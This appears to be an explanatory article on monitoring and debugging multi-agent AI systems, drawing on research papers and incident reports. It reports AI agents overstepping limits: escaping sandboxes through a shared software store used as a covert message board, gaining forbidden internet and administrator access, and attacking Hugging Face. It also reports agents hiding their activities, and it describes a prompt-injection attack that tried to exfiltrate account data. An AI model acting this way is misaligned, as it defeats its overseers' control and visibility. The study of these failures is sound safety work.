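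A principal may still want to know why an agent asked for more than it had agreed to take, because the cause affects what to do next. If the agent forgot that it had agreed to take 8 wood, the software could show it the agreement again just before it buys. If it remembered and asked for 10 anyway, a reminder probably won't help, and the software would have to block any purchase above 8. Blocking works in both cases without anyone having to guess the agent's intentions, but the agents must enter their agreement as numbers rather than as a vague promise such as "I'll probably go easy on the wood".

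## Logs and dashboards for the people who build agent systems

The people who build an agent system decide whether its agents' agreements exist as numbers that software can enforce, and which messages people can read afterwards. They don't agree on what those records are for. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had built multi-agent systems and heard about eight different ideas of what makes a system transparent.

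### What builders want to see

All 13 participants worked at one large technology company. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and the other five had roles such as product manager or designer. Each had built at least a prototype and used it in daily work. The interviews produced nine hours of recordings, and three researchers spent seven weeks agreeing on how to sort the answers into themes. Only one question was directly about transparency, but participants kept bringing it up while discussing other topics.

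Some participants wanted to see the agents' conversation. One said that if the agents work like a group chat, people should be able to scroll through all the messages, whereas a business process should be shown as a diagram. Another objected that the interface doesn't have to be a chat just because the agents talk to each other. Others took transparency to mean an audit log of what information an agent fetched, which tool it picked and why. One developer wanted to see what information each agent had at every moment, because bad information could enter the system that way. Participants concerned with compliance wanted to trace an answer back to the data behind it. Some preferred to give end users a short account of what the system does well and badly, which they expected to build trust.

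It's hard to serve users, developers and auditors with one screen. A summary that reassures a user may leave out the one message a developer needs to find a bug, and Naik and colleagues add that it may also omit what an auditor needs. The full conversation includes everything, but one participant complained that agents talk so much it is very difficult to keep track.

The "catch-22" in the title comes from a single participant. In this person's view, a business won't trust a system in the long term unless it can see what the system is doing, but prospective customers first want proof that the system works and ask for transparency only once they rely on it. Another participant said that developers, too, usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late, because they can't go back and log the run that failed.

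### How separate events become a trace

Suppose a coordinating agent plans a trip with the help of a researcher agent and a writer agent. The finished plan puts two nights in a hotel at 180, but the hotel charges 190 a night. A trace of the run might look like this:

| Span | Part of | Event | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | Coordinator starts | Plan a two-night trip |
| 2 | 1 | Researcher starts | "Find the hotel's price." |
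| 3 | 2 | Web request | Page lists 190 a night, or 90 in winter |
| 4 | 2 | Model call | Researcher replies: "The price is 90 a night." |
| 5 | 1 | Writer starts | "Write the plan. The hotel is 90 a night." |
| 6 | 5 | Model call | Writer replies: "Two nights, 180 in total." |

A span is one unit of work with a start and an end. All six spans have the same trace number because they belong to one task, and each also has the number of the larger span that contains it.

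The developer starts from the wrong total and works backwards. The writer multiplied correctly, using the price in its instructions. That price matches the researcher's reply in span 4, and the web page in span 3 listed both prices. So the researcher's message introduced the mistake.

The span numbers show that the researcher and the writer both worked for the coordinator, but not that the writer's 90 came from the researcher. To establish that, the developer has to match the content. If the log had left out the web page, the developer couldn't tell whether the researcher had misread the price or the website had listed the wrong one.

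AgentTrace (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) produces records of this kind by putting a wrapper around each of an agent's functions, so developers don't have to change the agent's own code. The wrapper writes a record when the function starts. When the function ends, it records how long the function took and a summary of the result, or the error if it failed. AgentTrace also records what the agent sends to and receives from its language model, and its contacts with outside systems such as websites and databases. It can save the model's reasoning separately, but only if the model marks that reasoning off from its answer. AlSayyad and colleagues designed the tool to slow agents down very little, but they report no measurements of its speed or of the faults it helps people find.

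*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and found that logging tools record what each agent does more consistently than what passes between agents. It compares 16 ways of logging and describes five that capture messages or handovers between agents or other components. AgentTrace is not among them. A log can therefore contain everything the researcher and the writer did without showing that one's output became the other's input. Few tools record an agent's permissions either, so a developer may be able to see that an agent changed a booking but not whether it was allowed to.

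### Noticing that a run has failed

Somebody has to notice that there is a faulty message before anyone can look for it. The wrong hotel price causes no crash or error code. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that conventional monitoring is inadequate for such failures, because a run can finish normally without having done the job. For example, a coding agent may successfully build a program that is still full of bugs.

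Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) try to solve this with LumiMAS, which learns what normal runs look like. It logs when the application starts and ends, when each agent starts and finishes, and every use of a model or tool. They collected more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and trained a neural network to compress and then reconstruct each run. The network reconstructs unusual runs less accurately than ones like those it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alert.

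One version of the detector uses only numbers, such as how long an agent took and how much text it processed. Another uses the text that the agents' models wrote, and a third combines the two. Solomon and colleagues compared all three with a language model that read each agent's input and output and judged whether something was wrong. The table gives the share of runs that each method classified correctly:

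| Fault | Numbers only | Text only | Combined | Language model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 57.4% |
| Bias | 58.6% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 90.7% |
| Attack through the user's request | 71.3% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Attack through a web page | 94.3% | 91.0% | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| False information planted in memory | 52.3% | 71.5% | 47.7% | 79.7% |

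Half of the 200 runs in each test were faulty, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The combined detector was very good at detecting attacks through a web page, which made agents loop, but no better than guessing at detecting planted memories. A planted memory changes what an agent writes but not necessarily how long it takes. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and the judge was GPT-4o. Both are now old, so a current model would probably be a better judge.

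The detector's main advantage is speed. It needed about 0.06 seconds per run, compared with more than 8 seconds for the fastest method that used a language model. It caught 76.8% of faulty runs but also flagged 26.7% of healthy ones. If one run in twenty is faulty, 1,000 runs would produce about 38 correct alerts and 254 false ones. In LumiMAS, a language model then checks each alert. This check cut the false alarm rate by about 60% on average, which would still leave about 100 false alerts in this example.

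The same model classifies faults by type, and it often labeled attacks as ordinary invented facts. A team that thinks its agent made something up will probably rewrite the agent's instructions instead of looking for an intruder.

### Finding the message at fault

After LumiMAS raises an alert, another language model reads the log in order and identifies the first agent that went wrong. Researchers call this task failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. In the hotel example, that step is the researcher's reply.

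A method can identify the agent at fault but not the step where it went wrong. If a researcher agent sent 12 messages, the developer still has 12 messages to read. The agent is also easier to guess than the step. In a team where one agent does most of the work, a method that always blames that agent could score fairly well.

Wang and colleagues' log survey compares 16 recent methods for diagnosing failures. Four identify the agent responsible for a failure, five identify the step, and seven can do both. All 16 analyse a run after it has ended, so they can help a developer fix the system but can't stop a bad message from reaching the next agent. They also all rely on some information beyond the log, such as the correct result or a set of diagnostic rules. Developers may not have the correct result for a task such as planning a holiday, so it is useful that *BLADE* (2026) tests failure attribution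 without it.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. A widely used benchmark, Who&When, has only 184 failed runs. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 came from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from Magentic-One, a team built by Microsoft. On 58 runs, a method that scores 50% could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 37% to 63%. Some papers also use more lenient scoring than others. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports an additional score that accepts a step close to the right one, and for one of its systems *BLADE* accepts any turn that the agent at fault took in the right round. This is reasonable because a developer who is pointed to a message two away from the error will probably find it, but it means that a higher percentage in one paper may only reflect an easier test.

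A more basic difficulty is that a failure may not have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has several experts label the same runs because they can reasonably disagree about which steps led to the failure. One developer might blame the researcher for quoting the winter price, while another might blame the coordinator for never telling the researcher the travel dates. Wang, Pei and colleagues also note that planning failures often can't be blamed on one agent. This happened in Flater's factory, where each workcell bid sensibly by its own rules but a job still went unassigned.

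A developer can test a suspicion by changing a message and rerunning the steps after it. The log survey describes a tool called AGDebugger that allows this by saving checkpoints during a run. If the developer changes 90 to 190 in the researcher's reply and the plan comes out right, correcting that reply is at least one way to fix the plan. Adding the travel dates to the coordinator's first instruction might work too, so the test finds useful repairs but doesn't settle which agent was at fault. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so one successful rerun could be luck.

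### Checking the log against the computer

Everything described so far depends on the agent software's own records, which can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft experiment in which people used an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the browser showed only two items.

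Operators at the Jülich solar plant could check their agents against the plant's instruments, and AgentSight offers a similar check for agents that work on a computer. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AgentSight* that an agent's ordinary log may contain only the entry "execute script", while the script starts other programs, changes files and sends data. Conventional security tools record those actions but not what the agent was trying to do.

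AgentSight monitors an agent from outside the agent's software. It reads the decrypted traffic between the agent and its language model, and records the agent's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or connect to a server. To link the two, it tracks the programs that the agent started and any programs those started in turn, looks for actions that follow a model's reply within a fraction of a second, and matches details such as file names in the reply with those in the action. A second language model checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

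Zheng and colleagues tried this on a coding agent that they had asked to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden command to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server, supposedly as part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task and gave a high score for an attack.

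They also monitored six coding agents working together, which produced 3,153 events even after merging. Sometimes an agent had to wait because another had locked a file it needed. A message log could easily miss such a delay, because a waiting agent has no need to send a message.

Monitoring with AgentSight slowed three programming tasks only slightly, by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, or 2.9% on average, though Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with it and three times without. The evidence on detection is much weaker, consisting of three case studies with no count of how many attacks AgentSight misses or how often it raises a false alarm. The tool also follows only the agent and the programs descended from it, so it might miss a job that the agent set up to run overnight through the computer's own scheduler.

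### Summarising a run in layers

Even after events are merged, thousands can remain. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the agents left more messages and files than any person could read in full. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers start with a summary and open only the parts they need.

In initial interviews, eight developers described how they currently diagnose failures. All eight found it mentally demanding to get an overview from the logs. Some took notes to reconstruct the agents' plans, and one regularly had to work out whether the agents had done what they planned, because the logs didn't record it. Another warned against judging one action in isolation, since a later action may make up for an earlier failure.

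DiLLS therefore has three layers. The top layer is a table of the agents' plans, with each action marked as completed, failed or not started. Clicking an action opens the middle layer, a list of the operations that went into it, such as a search or an attempt to read a file, with a short description of each result. The bottom layer is the original log. DiLLS gets the information for the upper two layers by prompting the agents to assess their own progress and explain why a plan failed.

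Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS with 12 people who had built multi-agent systems, mostly for research. The participants examined runs in which Magentic-One had answered a question wrongly. One question was how many more items in a table from a 2001 article were about dogs than about owners. Each participant spent up to 20 minutes on one run with DiLLS and up to 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chronological log. The researchers balanced which runs went with which tool.

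| | Ordinary log | DiLLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in own findings (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures that only one of three people reported | 50% | 17% |
| Failures that all three people reported | 20% | 58% |

Participants also found DiLLS less demanding to use. It helped them most in finding bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot in an ordinary log because the plan and the action can be far apart. One experienced developer had never realised that agents could skip a task.

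These are substantial gains, but Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so they couldn't check whether the extra ones were real. They asked participants to point to evidence for each failure, which should have prevented pure guesses. Nobody tried to repair the system, which would have been a better test of whether they understood it.

The higher agreement is encouraging but ambiguous. Three people may agree because they all found the real problem, or because they all saw the same action marked "failed", a label that the agents' own assessments helped to produce.

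One participant used such a summary well. The agents had rated a step in a revised plan as progress, but they had only found the article's web address again and failed, as before, to get the information from it. Instead of trusting the rating, the participant noticed the repetition, opened the details and concluded that the agents weren't taking their earlier attempts into account.

### When confidence rises and accuracy doesn't

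Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers, so they could measure whether people's judgements were correct. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants were using a single agent, not developing a team of agents, but like developers they had to find an error in a long record.

The first study showed how easily people miss errors in a full record. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

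In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The last was a checklist of what a correct answer required, together with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could always open the full record as well, and afterwards they ranked all four from 1 (best) to 4:

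| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time per task | Rank for preference | Rank for helping to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 390 seconds | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full record | Not tested alone | Not tested alone | 3.00 | 2.00 |

People liked the full record least but thought it the most helpful for checking. A designer who asked only which display they preferred would have dropped it. The flowchart probably did badly because it made the agent's approach look sensible. Several participants accepted a wrong answer, explaining that they would have taken a similar approach. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy down the wrong price. The three displays came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference in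 errors caught.

The third study was a fairer comparison. New participants judged four answers with the full record and four with an improved display, which added the checklist and linked each item to the relevant place in the record. They were right 35 times out of 48 with the full record and 37 with the new display. Average time fell only from 233 to 221 seconds, though people who correctly spotted a wrong answer saved about 40 seconds.

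Confidence rose more clearly, from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. It rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, from an average of 3.64 with the full record to 4.82 with the new display. One likely reason is that the checklist put a green tick next to any requirement that the agent's record showed as met, even if the record was wrong.

The study was too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, and participants could use the web to work out the answer themselves, which may have made the two displays look more alike than they would in daily use. Still, people in both studies felt surer of their conclusions, and only Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could check those conclusions, which had hardly improved. This is a good reason not to treat the higher confidence in the DiLLS study as evidence of better diagnosis.

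Results may be better when developers look for a specific bug. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested a debugger that shows a coding agent's run as a structured conversation and lets developers inspect and change the run as it happens. The 12 participants understood the runs about as well with the debugger (67%) as without it (64%). But Hutter and Pradel report that it helped participants find bugs in the agent's program, which they did only 17% of the time without it.

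### What to keep and what to condense

A summary should probably supplement the full log so that people can check the summary against it. Wang and colleagues warn in their log survey that the same log can produce different summaries, depending on the model or person that divides it up and labels it. Some tools also reconstruct reasoning that the agent never wrote down. If a dashboard doesn't mark this text as a guess, a developer could mistake it for the agent's actual reasoning. Links from each statement to the original message make checking easier, but people in the Microsoft study still accepted wrong answers when they used the improved display, which had such links.

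Showing what the agents didn't do might help more. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. In the hotel example, a reader could spot the mistake in a few seconds from the line "travel dates unknown; used the winter price", but not from a summary that lists only completed steps.

Full logs also create a privacy problem. AgentTrace can store database queries and the headers of web requests, which often contain login details. AgentSight reads the agent's decrypted conversations with its model, including any customer data in them. Showing developers only a summary would limit how many people see this material, but the model that writes the summary would still have to read it. The company would also have to keep the original if it wanted anyone to be able to check the summary.

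A team could also keep less text, and the LumiMAS results suggest what it would lose. The detector that used only numbers did about as well as the combined one at detecting invented facts and attacks through a web page. A team could therefore keep timings and counts for every run and delete most of the messages after a few days. But the numbers-only detector did little better than chance on planted memories, and a developer can't tell from timings and counts which message contained the wrong price. If a customer complained about the hotel bill a month later, the team could look up how long the researcher agent had taken to reply but might no longer have the message itself.

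## A simulated town whose agents developed their own phrases

Keeping every message doesn't help much if readers can't follow them. In September 2026 Emergence, an AI company in New York, reported that agents in its simulated towns had begun using phrases nobody had taught them. In some towns, reviewers couldn't follow about half the messages. The published examples look more like the shorthand of a close team than the secret language several newspapers described, and they were written in prose that was hard to read to begin with.

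### Eight towns, sixteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) introduced the company's platform in May. The paper argues that most tests of agents resemble exams, with a separate task and a score within hours, whereas changes in behaviour may take weeks to appear. The agents therefore live in a simulated town for days on end. They have roles and memories, earn and spend money, vote, and can amend the town's constitution. They can use more than 120 tools, including a web browser, and they receive real news and New York's real weather.

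The phrases come from the second of two experiments described in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report of 15 September by Robert Booth. Eighty agents lived in eight separate towns for sixteen days. In each of seven towns, all ten agents ran on a single model: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth town mixed the models. Emergence had also added a central bank and a reputation system, and SmarterArticles points out that agents with a reputation to lose have more reason to develop words for trust.

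The agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models, or about 660 a day for each agent. Emergence published replays of every town and the files needed to configure them. As of late September, it had announced but not yet released the full transcripts that its claims about language are based on.

### One phrase, five thousand times

The best-known phrase is "the ledger remembers". According to SmarterArticles, an agent running on Mistral's model sent it to its colleagues as a warning after finishing a piece of work. Another agent understood and passed it on, and by the end the agents had used it more than 5,000 times. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, explains that it came to mean that past actions would count against you. The town had a reputation system, so this was almost literally true.

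If all the uses came from one town, each of its ten agents wrote the phrase about 500 times, or roughly 30 times a day. At that rate, the agents probably used it as a stock ending as often as a warning. A reader who knows what the phrase means still has to check the earlier messages to tell whether an agent was threatening a debtor or just signing off.

The phrase may not have spread from one agent to all the others. *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports almost 5,000 uses of a slightly longer version, "ledger remembers who", and attributes it to several models. Agents in separate towns couldn't have copied it from each other. They may have come up with the same metaphor independently because their economies were similar. The full transcripts would show whether each agent had received a message containing the phrase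 before first using it.

Baronchelli also co-wrote *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which tracks the names agents coined in about 2.6 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Adoption was linked to exposure and was highest near the agent that coined the name. A phrase used 5,000 times is therefore an exception, and most odd wording in a log like this will be names that hardly any agents adopted.

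Other phrases from the Emergence towns have fairly ordinary meanings once somebody explains them:

| Phrase | Used by | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name-first | Claude agents | Attaching your own name to a claim and so taking responsibility for it |
| Clean null | OpenAI agents | A confirmed absence of a signal, treated as evidence |
| Cold read | Agents in the mixed town | A check by someone with no stake in the outcome |
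| Forge-smith | DeepSeek agents | An agent that builds tools for others |

### What the reviewers couldn't follow

According to SmarterArticles, reviewers in the first days couldn't follow roughly 55% of the messages from the Gemini agents, about 50% from the OpenAI agents, over 40% from the Claude agents and about 20% from the DeepSeek agents. TIC's en la Web puts the figure below 5% for Qwen and Mistral, and reports that the Grok town lasted less than half of the sixteen days.

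Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, concluded that observability is not the same as understandability. He is surely right. Flater's developers had the same problem in 2001, when they could recall every message in their simulated factory but couldn't tell why a job was left over. The percentages don't show that a shared dialect was the cause, though.

The most famous phrase came from a Mistral agent, yet Mistral's town was one of the easiest to follow, so a group can evidently repeat a phrase thousands of times and remain understandable. The reviewers were also lost in the first days, before a shared vocabulary had much time to build up. Much of the difficulty may therefore have come from how the models write in any setting.

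*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studied nine recent models in conversations with simulated users and in programming sessions. All nine used more rare word combinations than human writers do, and more often described lifeless things as doing what only living things can do. Most also used longer chains of nouns. Obscure phrases can arise without a group of agents developing them. One coding agent, for example, repeatedly wrote that tests were "verified red against the original", which presumably meant that they failed on the old code. The study didn't include the models in the Emergence towns, and it measured features that usually slow readers down rather than testing what readers understood.

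The reviewers' figures may also be too low, because they count only the messages that reviewers knew they couldn't follow. "Cold read" already has a meaning in the theatre, where an actor reads a script without preparation. A reviewer who knew that meaning might think an agent had only skimmed a document, and so never report a problem. An obviously strange phrase such as "forge-smith" is safer, because the reader will at least look it up.

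Emergence ran each town only once, as Baronchelli notes, so the difference between 55% for Gemini and 20% for DeepSeek could come from the models or from something that happened early in one town.

### Secret language or shorthand

The headlines went much further than the findings. *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (Euronews, 2026) at least described only people's failure to understand. *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (Tech Times UK, 2026) called the phrases codes, and *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) attributed a motive to the agents.

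Baronchelli objects that nobody has shown that the agents invented a new language or hid their conversations on purpose. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything.

One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The sentence is strange, but a reader who knows that "cold hands" were independent reviewers can work out that the paper had gone through three independent reviews and improved with each. Tony Thorne, who runs an archive of slang at King's College London, compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake*.

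A DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted" is harder to understand. Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset, and to ghost someone is to stop answering them. A reader can look up every word and still not know what the valve is. The explanation may be in earlier messages, or the agent may have had nothing definite in mind.

According to a 华尔街见闻 news flash that credits Bloomberg, the researchers also said that agents tried to hide their activities after Emergence introduced phishing attacks and false information into the towns. This is worrying, but it is separate from the odd phrases, because an agent can conceal something in plain English, as the negotiating agents did when they gave their users a false price.

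Groups form shared words without planning to, and Baronchelli has studied this for twenty years. In a simple model from 2006, agents met in pairs, proposed names for things and learned from each meeting, and one name could eventually prevail. In a 2015 experiment, pairs of people named a face and earned money if their names matched. When anyone could be paired with anyone else, the group settled on a single name, although no participant could see what the whole group was doing. Groups of language models later did much the same. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also developed a cryptic shorthand.

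### Facebook's negotiation bots

The press had run stories about a secret machine language before. In June 2017, Facebook's AI laboratory published research on two programs that learned to bargain over a set of items. According to SmarterArticles, the training rewarded the programs for getting a good deal but not for using grammatical English.

When the two programs trained against each other, their wording drifted into repetitive strings that looked like nonsense but still did well in the negotiation. Suppose one program starts repeating a word to emphasize its request for an item, and the other learns to respond correctly. Both then score as well as they would with a proper sentence, so the training doesn't correct the drift. The researchers wanted programs that could talk to people, so they changed the training to keep the language humanlike.

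News reports misrepresented this as Facebook panicking and shutting down an AI because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, a visiting researcher at the laboratory, worked hard to correct them.

The agents in the Emergence towns, by contrast, ran on finished commercial models, and nobody rewarded them for new expressions, so a phrase could persist only in their messages and memories. But the earlier training of those models may have had a similar gap, since much of it rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming, whether or not a person can easily read them.

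Clark and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a small model that turned structured descriptions of events into English sentences. They rewarded correct sentences and subtracted points for length. Without a second penalty that kept the model close to its original wording, even the smallest length penalty made it choose the shorter of two phrasings almost every time. People vary their choice with the context, for example by including an optional "that" more often when what follows is hard to predict. The model also began to drop "that" in constructions it hadn't practised. This shows that pressure for brevity can make a model drop optional words, but not that it explains how any commercial model writes.

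The Emergence examples are still recognisably English, but under more pressure agents can develop a language of their own. *GlossoGen* (2026) put language-model agents in an emergency-response exercise in which each agent had different information and a limited message budget. When the agents could also discuss afterwards what had gone wrong, capable models created non-English languages with their own grammatical rules. New agents could learn these languages, and so could some models that were too weak to create one. It is therefore possible for a log to be in a language the agents invented, and designers who strictly limit the length of messages should probably expect this.

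### A test with outside readers

A fairly simple experiment could help show whether the phrases are shorthand or a private code. Researchers would pick messages at random from those that led to a visible action, such as an agent reviewing a document or refusing a payment. Outside readers would then guess which of four actions followed each message. Researchers would check the guesses against what actually happened rather than ask an agent what it meant, since its explanation could be wrong.

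One group of readers would see only the message. Another would also see the twenty messages before it, and a third could search the town's whole history up to that point. The agents in the town would answer the same questions. The results could point to quite different problems:

| Who predicts the action well | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders with the history, and the town's agents | Shorthand that a reader can learn |
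| Only the town's agents | A code that the history doesn't explain |
| Neither outsiders nor the town's agents | Wording with no settled meaning |

If readers were right 35% of the time with the message alone and 85% with the history, anyone willing to search the history could understand the messages. If readers stayed at 35% even with the history while the agents scored 85%, there would be some basis for saying the agents had a secret language.

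Testing a fresh copy of the same model, with no memory of the town, would also help. If it understood "cold hands" as well as the town's agents did, the phrase would come from how the model writes, not from the group. The researchers should also include messages from a human team, such as engineers who have worked together for years. Outsiders might well fail to understand half of those messages, and a figure of 50% for agents would then be unremarkable.

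None of this would show whether the agents meant to hide anything. To test that, researchers could tell some agents that people were reading their messages and see whether those agents became harder to understand. In Baronchelli's naming study, agents in a simulated town tried to write outside their simulation, and a burst of new names followed. This is worth following up because it could be a sign of concealment, but the agents may just have needed names for the parts of a new project.

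### Why plain wording may not be enough

One remedy is to tell agents to write plainly, though easier sentences aren't necessarily more informative. Developers can influence how plainly agents write to some extent. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features.

An overseer's aim is monitorability, which is how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its visible reasoning and actions. Plain wording could still fall short of this aim in two ways.

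If an agent doesn't write down some of its reasoning, even its clearest message may leave out the part that mattered. If a model can adjust its text on request, readers can infer little from a change in the text about whether the process behind it has become easier to see.

Suppose the Claude agent had followed an instruction to write plainly and reported that three independent reviewers had checked and improved the paper. A stranger could now understand the claim, but would still have to look in the log to find out whether the three reviews took place. The plain version may even be riskier, because it sounds like an ordinary statement of fact, and a reader might check it less carefully than one about cold hands. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something similar when a better display made people more confident in their judgements of an agent's work but hardly more accurate.

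An agent asked to rephrase the message about the valve could do worse. It might write that a fee on idle money, together with a shared memory, makes a system nobody can ignore. That is readable, but if the original had no definite meaning, the agent has made one up. Testing whether an instruction to write plainly works would require measuring whether readers predict the agents' next actions better, not only whether they find the messages clearer.

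### What the remedies cost

A fixed vocabulary would give every message a label from a set list, as in FIPA's standard, so that a program could count refusals or find every review. It works best where designers know in advance what agents will need to say, as in a warehouse. In a town where agents can amend the constitution, they will constantly need names for new things. In follow-up experiments in Baronchelli's naming study, agents introduced labels even for objects with no distinguishing features. Agents forbidden to coin a phrase such as "cold read" might start using "review" in the same narrow sense, which an outsider would be less likely to notice than a new phrase.

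A glossary lets the agents coin words freely and explains those words to people. It could be short, since few names become shared, and a program could find the candidates by counting. Keeping it up to date would be more work, because names for tools and proposals sometimes spread through a whole town within hours. A weekly update would come too late for somebody following the messages live. In *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, City St George's describes how small, committed groups of agents could lead everyone else to adopt a new name. Each entry would need dates so that a reader of an old message doesn't apply a newer meaning.

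Each group of agents would also need its own glossary, because separate groups settle on different conventions. Someone would have to compile it from the messages. If an agent wrote the entry for "cold read", a reader would want to compare it with a few actual uses, because the entry would itself be a claim by an agent.

Translation by another model would save people this work. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues tried such translation on much stranger material, codes that agents had developed in training. They used machine translation to decipher the codes without any examples that paired them with English.

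An ordinary translation program can already make difficult English easier to read. When Clark and colleagues translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, rare word combinations and other hard-to-read features generally became less common. But they translated each sentence separately, and a single sentence doesn't show that "cold hands" means reviewers. The translator also needs the group's history, which makes every translation slower and more expensive. It may also turn a meaningless message into a confident statement. A safeguard would be to use two translators from different companies, show the original next to both versions, and flag messages where the versions differ in meaning. This would roughly double the cost, and both translators could still make the same mistake.

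Brevity is useful when agents write a great deal. *When LLMs Develop Languages* has agents invent compact notations for their reasoning, with no concern for human readers, and keeps those that lead to correct answers with less text. The phrases in the Emergence towns, however, saved very little text. Agents in the mixed town wrote "cold read" 1,472 times. Writing "check by someone with no stake in the outcome" each time instead would have added about 10,000 words over sixteen days, in an experiment whose models processed close to 50 billion tokens, or fragments of words. A company could therefore tell its agents to write such phrases out in full, and use translation only when a message was still unclear.

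## An unplanned message board in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Emergence set up the towns where its agents talked, and it knew where to find their messages. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged messages on a board that nobody had set up for them. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. Almost all of the messages survived, but OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

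Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research wrote the second report and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR and Redwood both study risks from AI.

### How a software store became a message board

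The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a particular security flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but they all installed software from the same internal store, a product called Artifactory.

Agents could create folders in this store and see each other's folders, so they could use folder names to send messages. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and used a folder name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its reasoning.

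Impossible tasks drove much of this. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings without the tool. During training, some agents left notes in shared storage, either as a memory aid or to test the system, and agents that found them inferred that other agents were present. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. In one training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more common.

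A company that logged only its official collaboration tool would have no record of this. Any place where one agent can write and another can read may become a channel, even if its builders don't think of it as one. When OpenAI finally shut the communication down, its staff disabled 311 repositories within the store.

### Who noticed what, and when

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several times before they understood it:

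| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with the help of notes on an early board | An internal team observed an agent using the board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders found the board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
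| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store, which went down | Responders found that agents had gained administrator powers, and took the store offline |
| 7–8 July | Started a new board after the tests resumed | OpenAI reports no alert |
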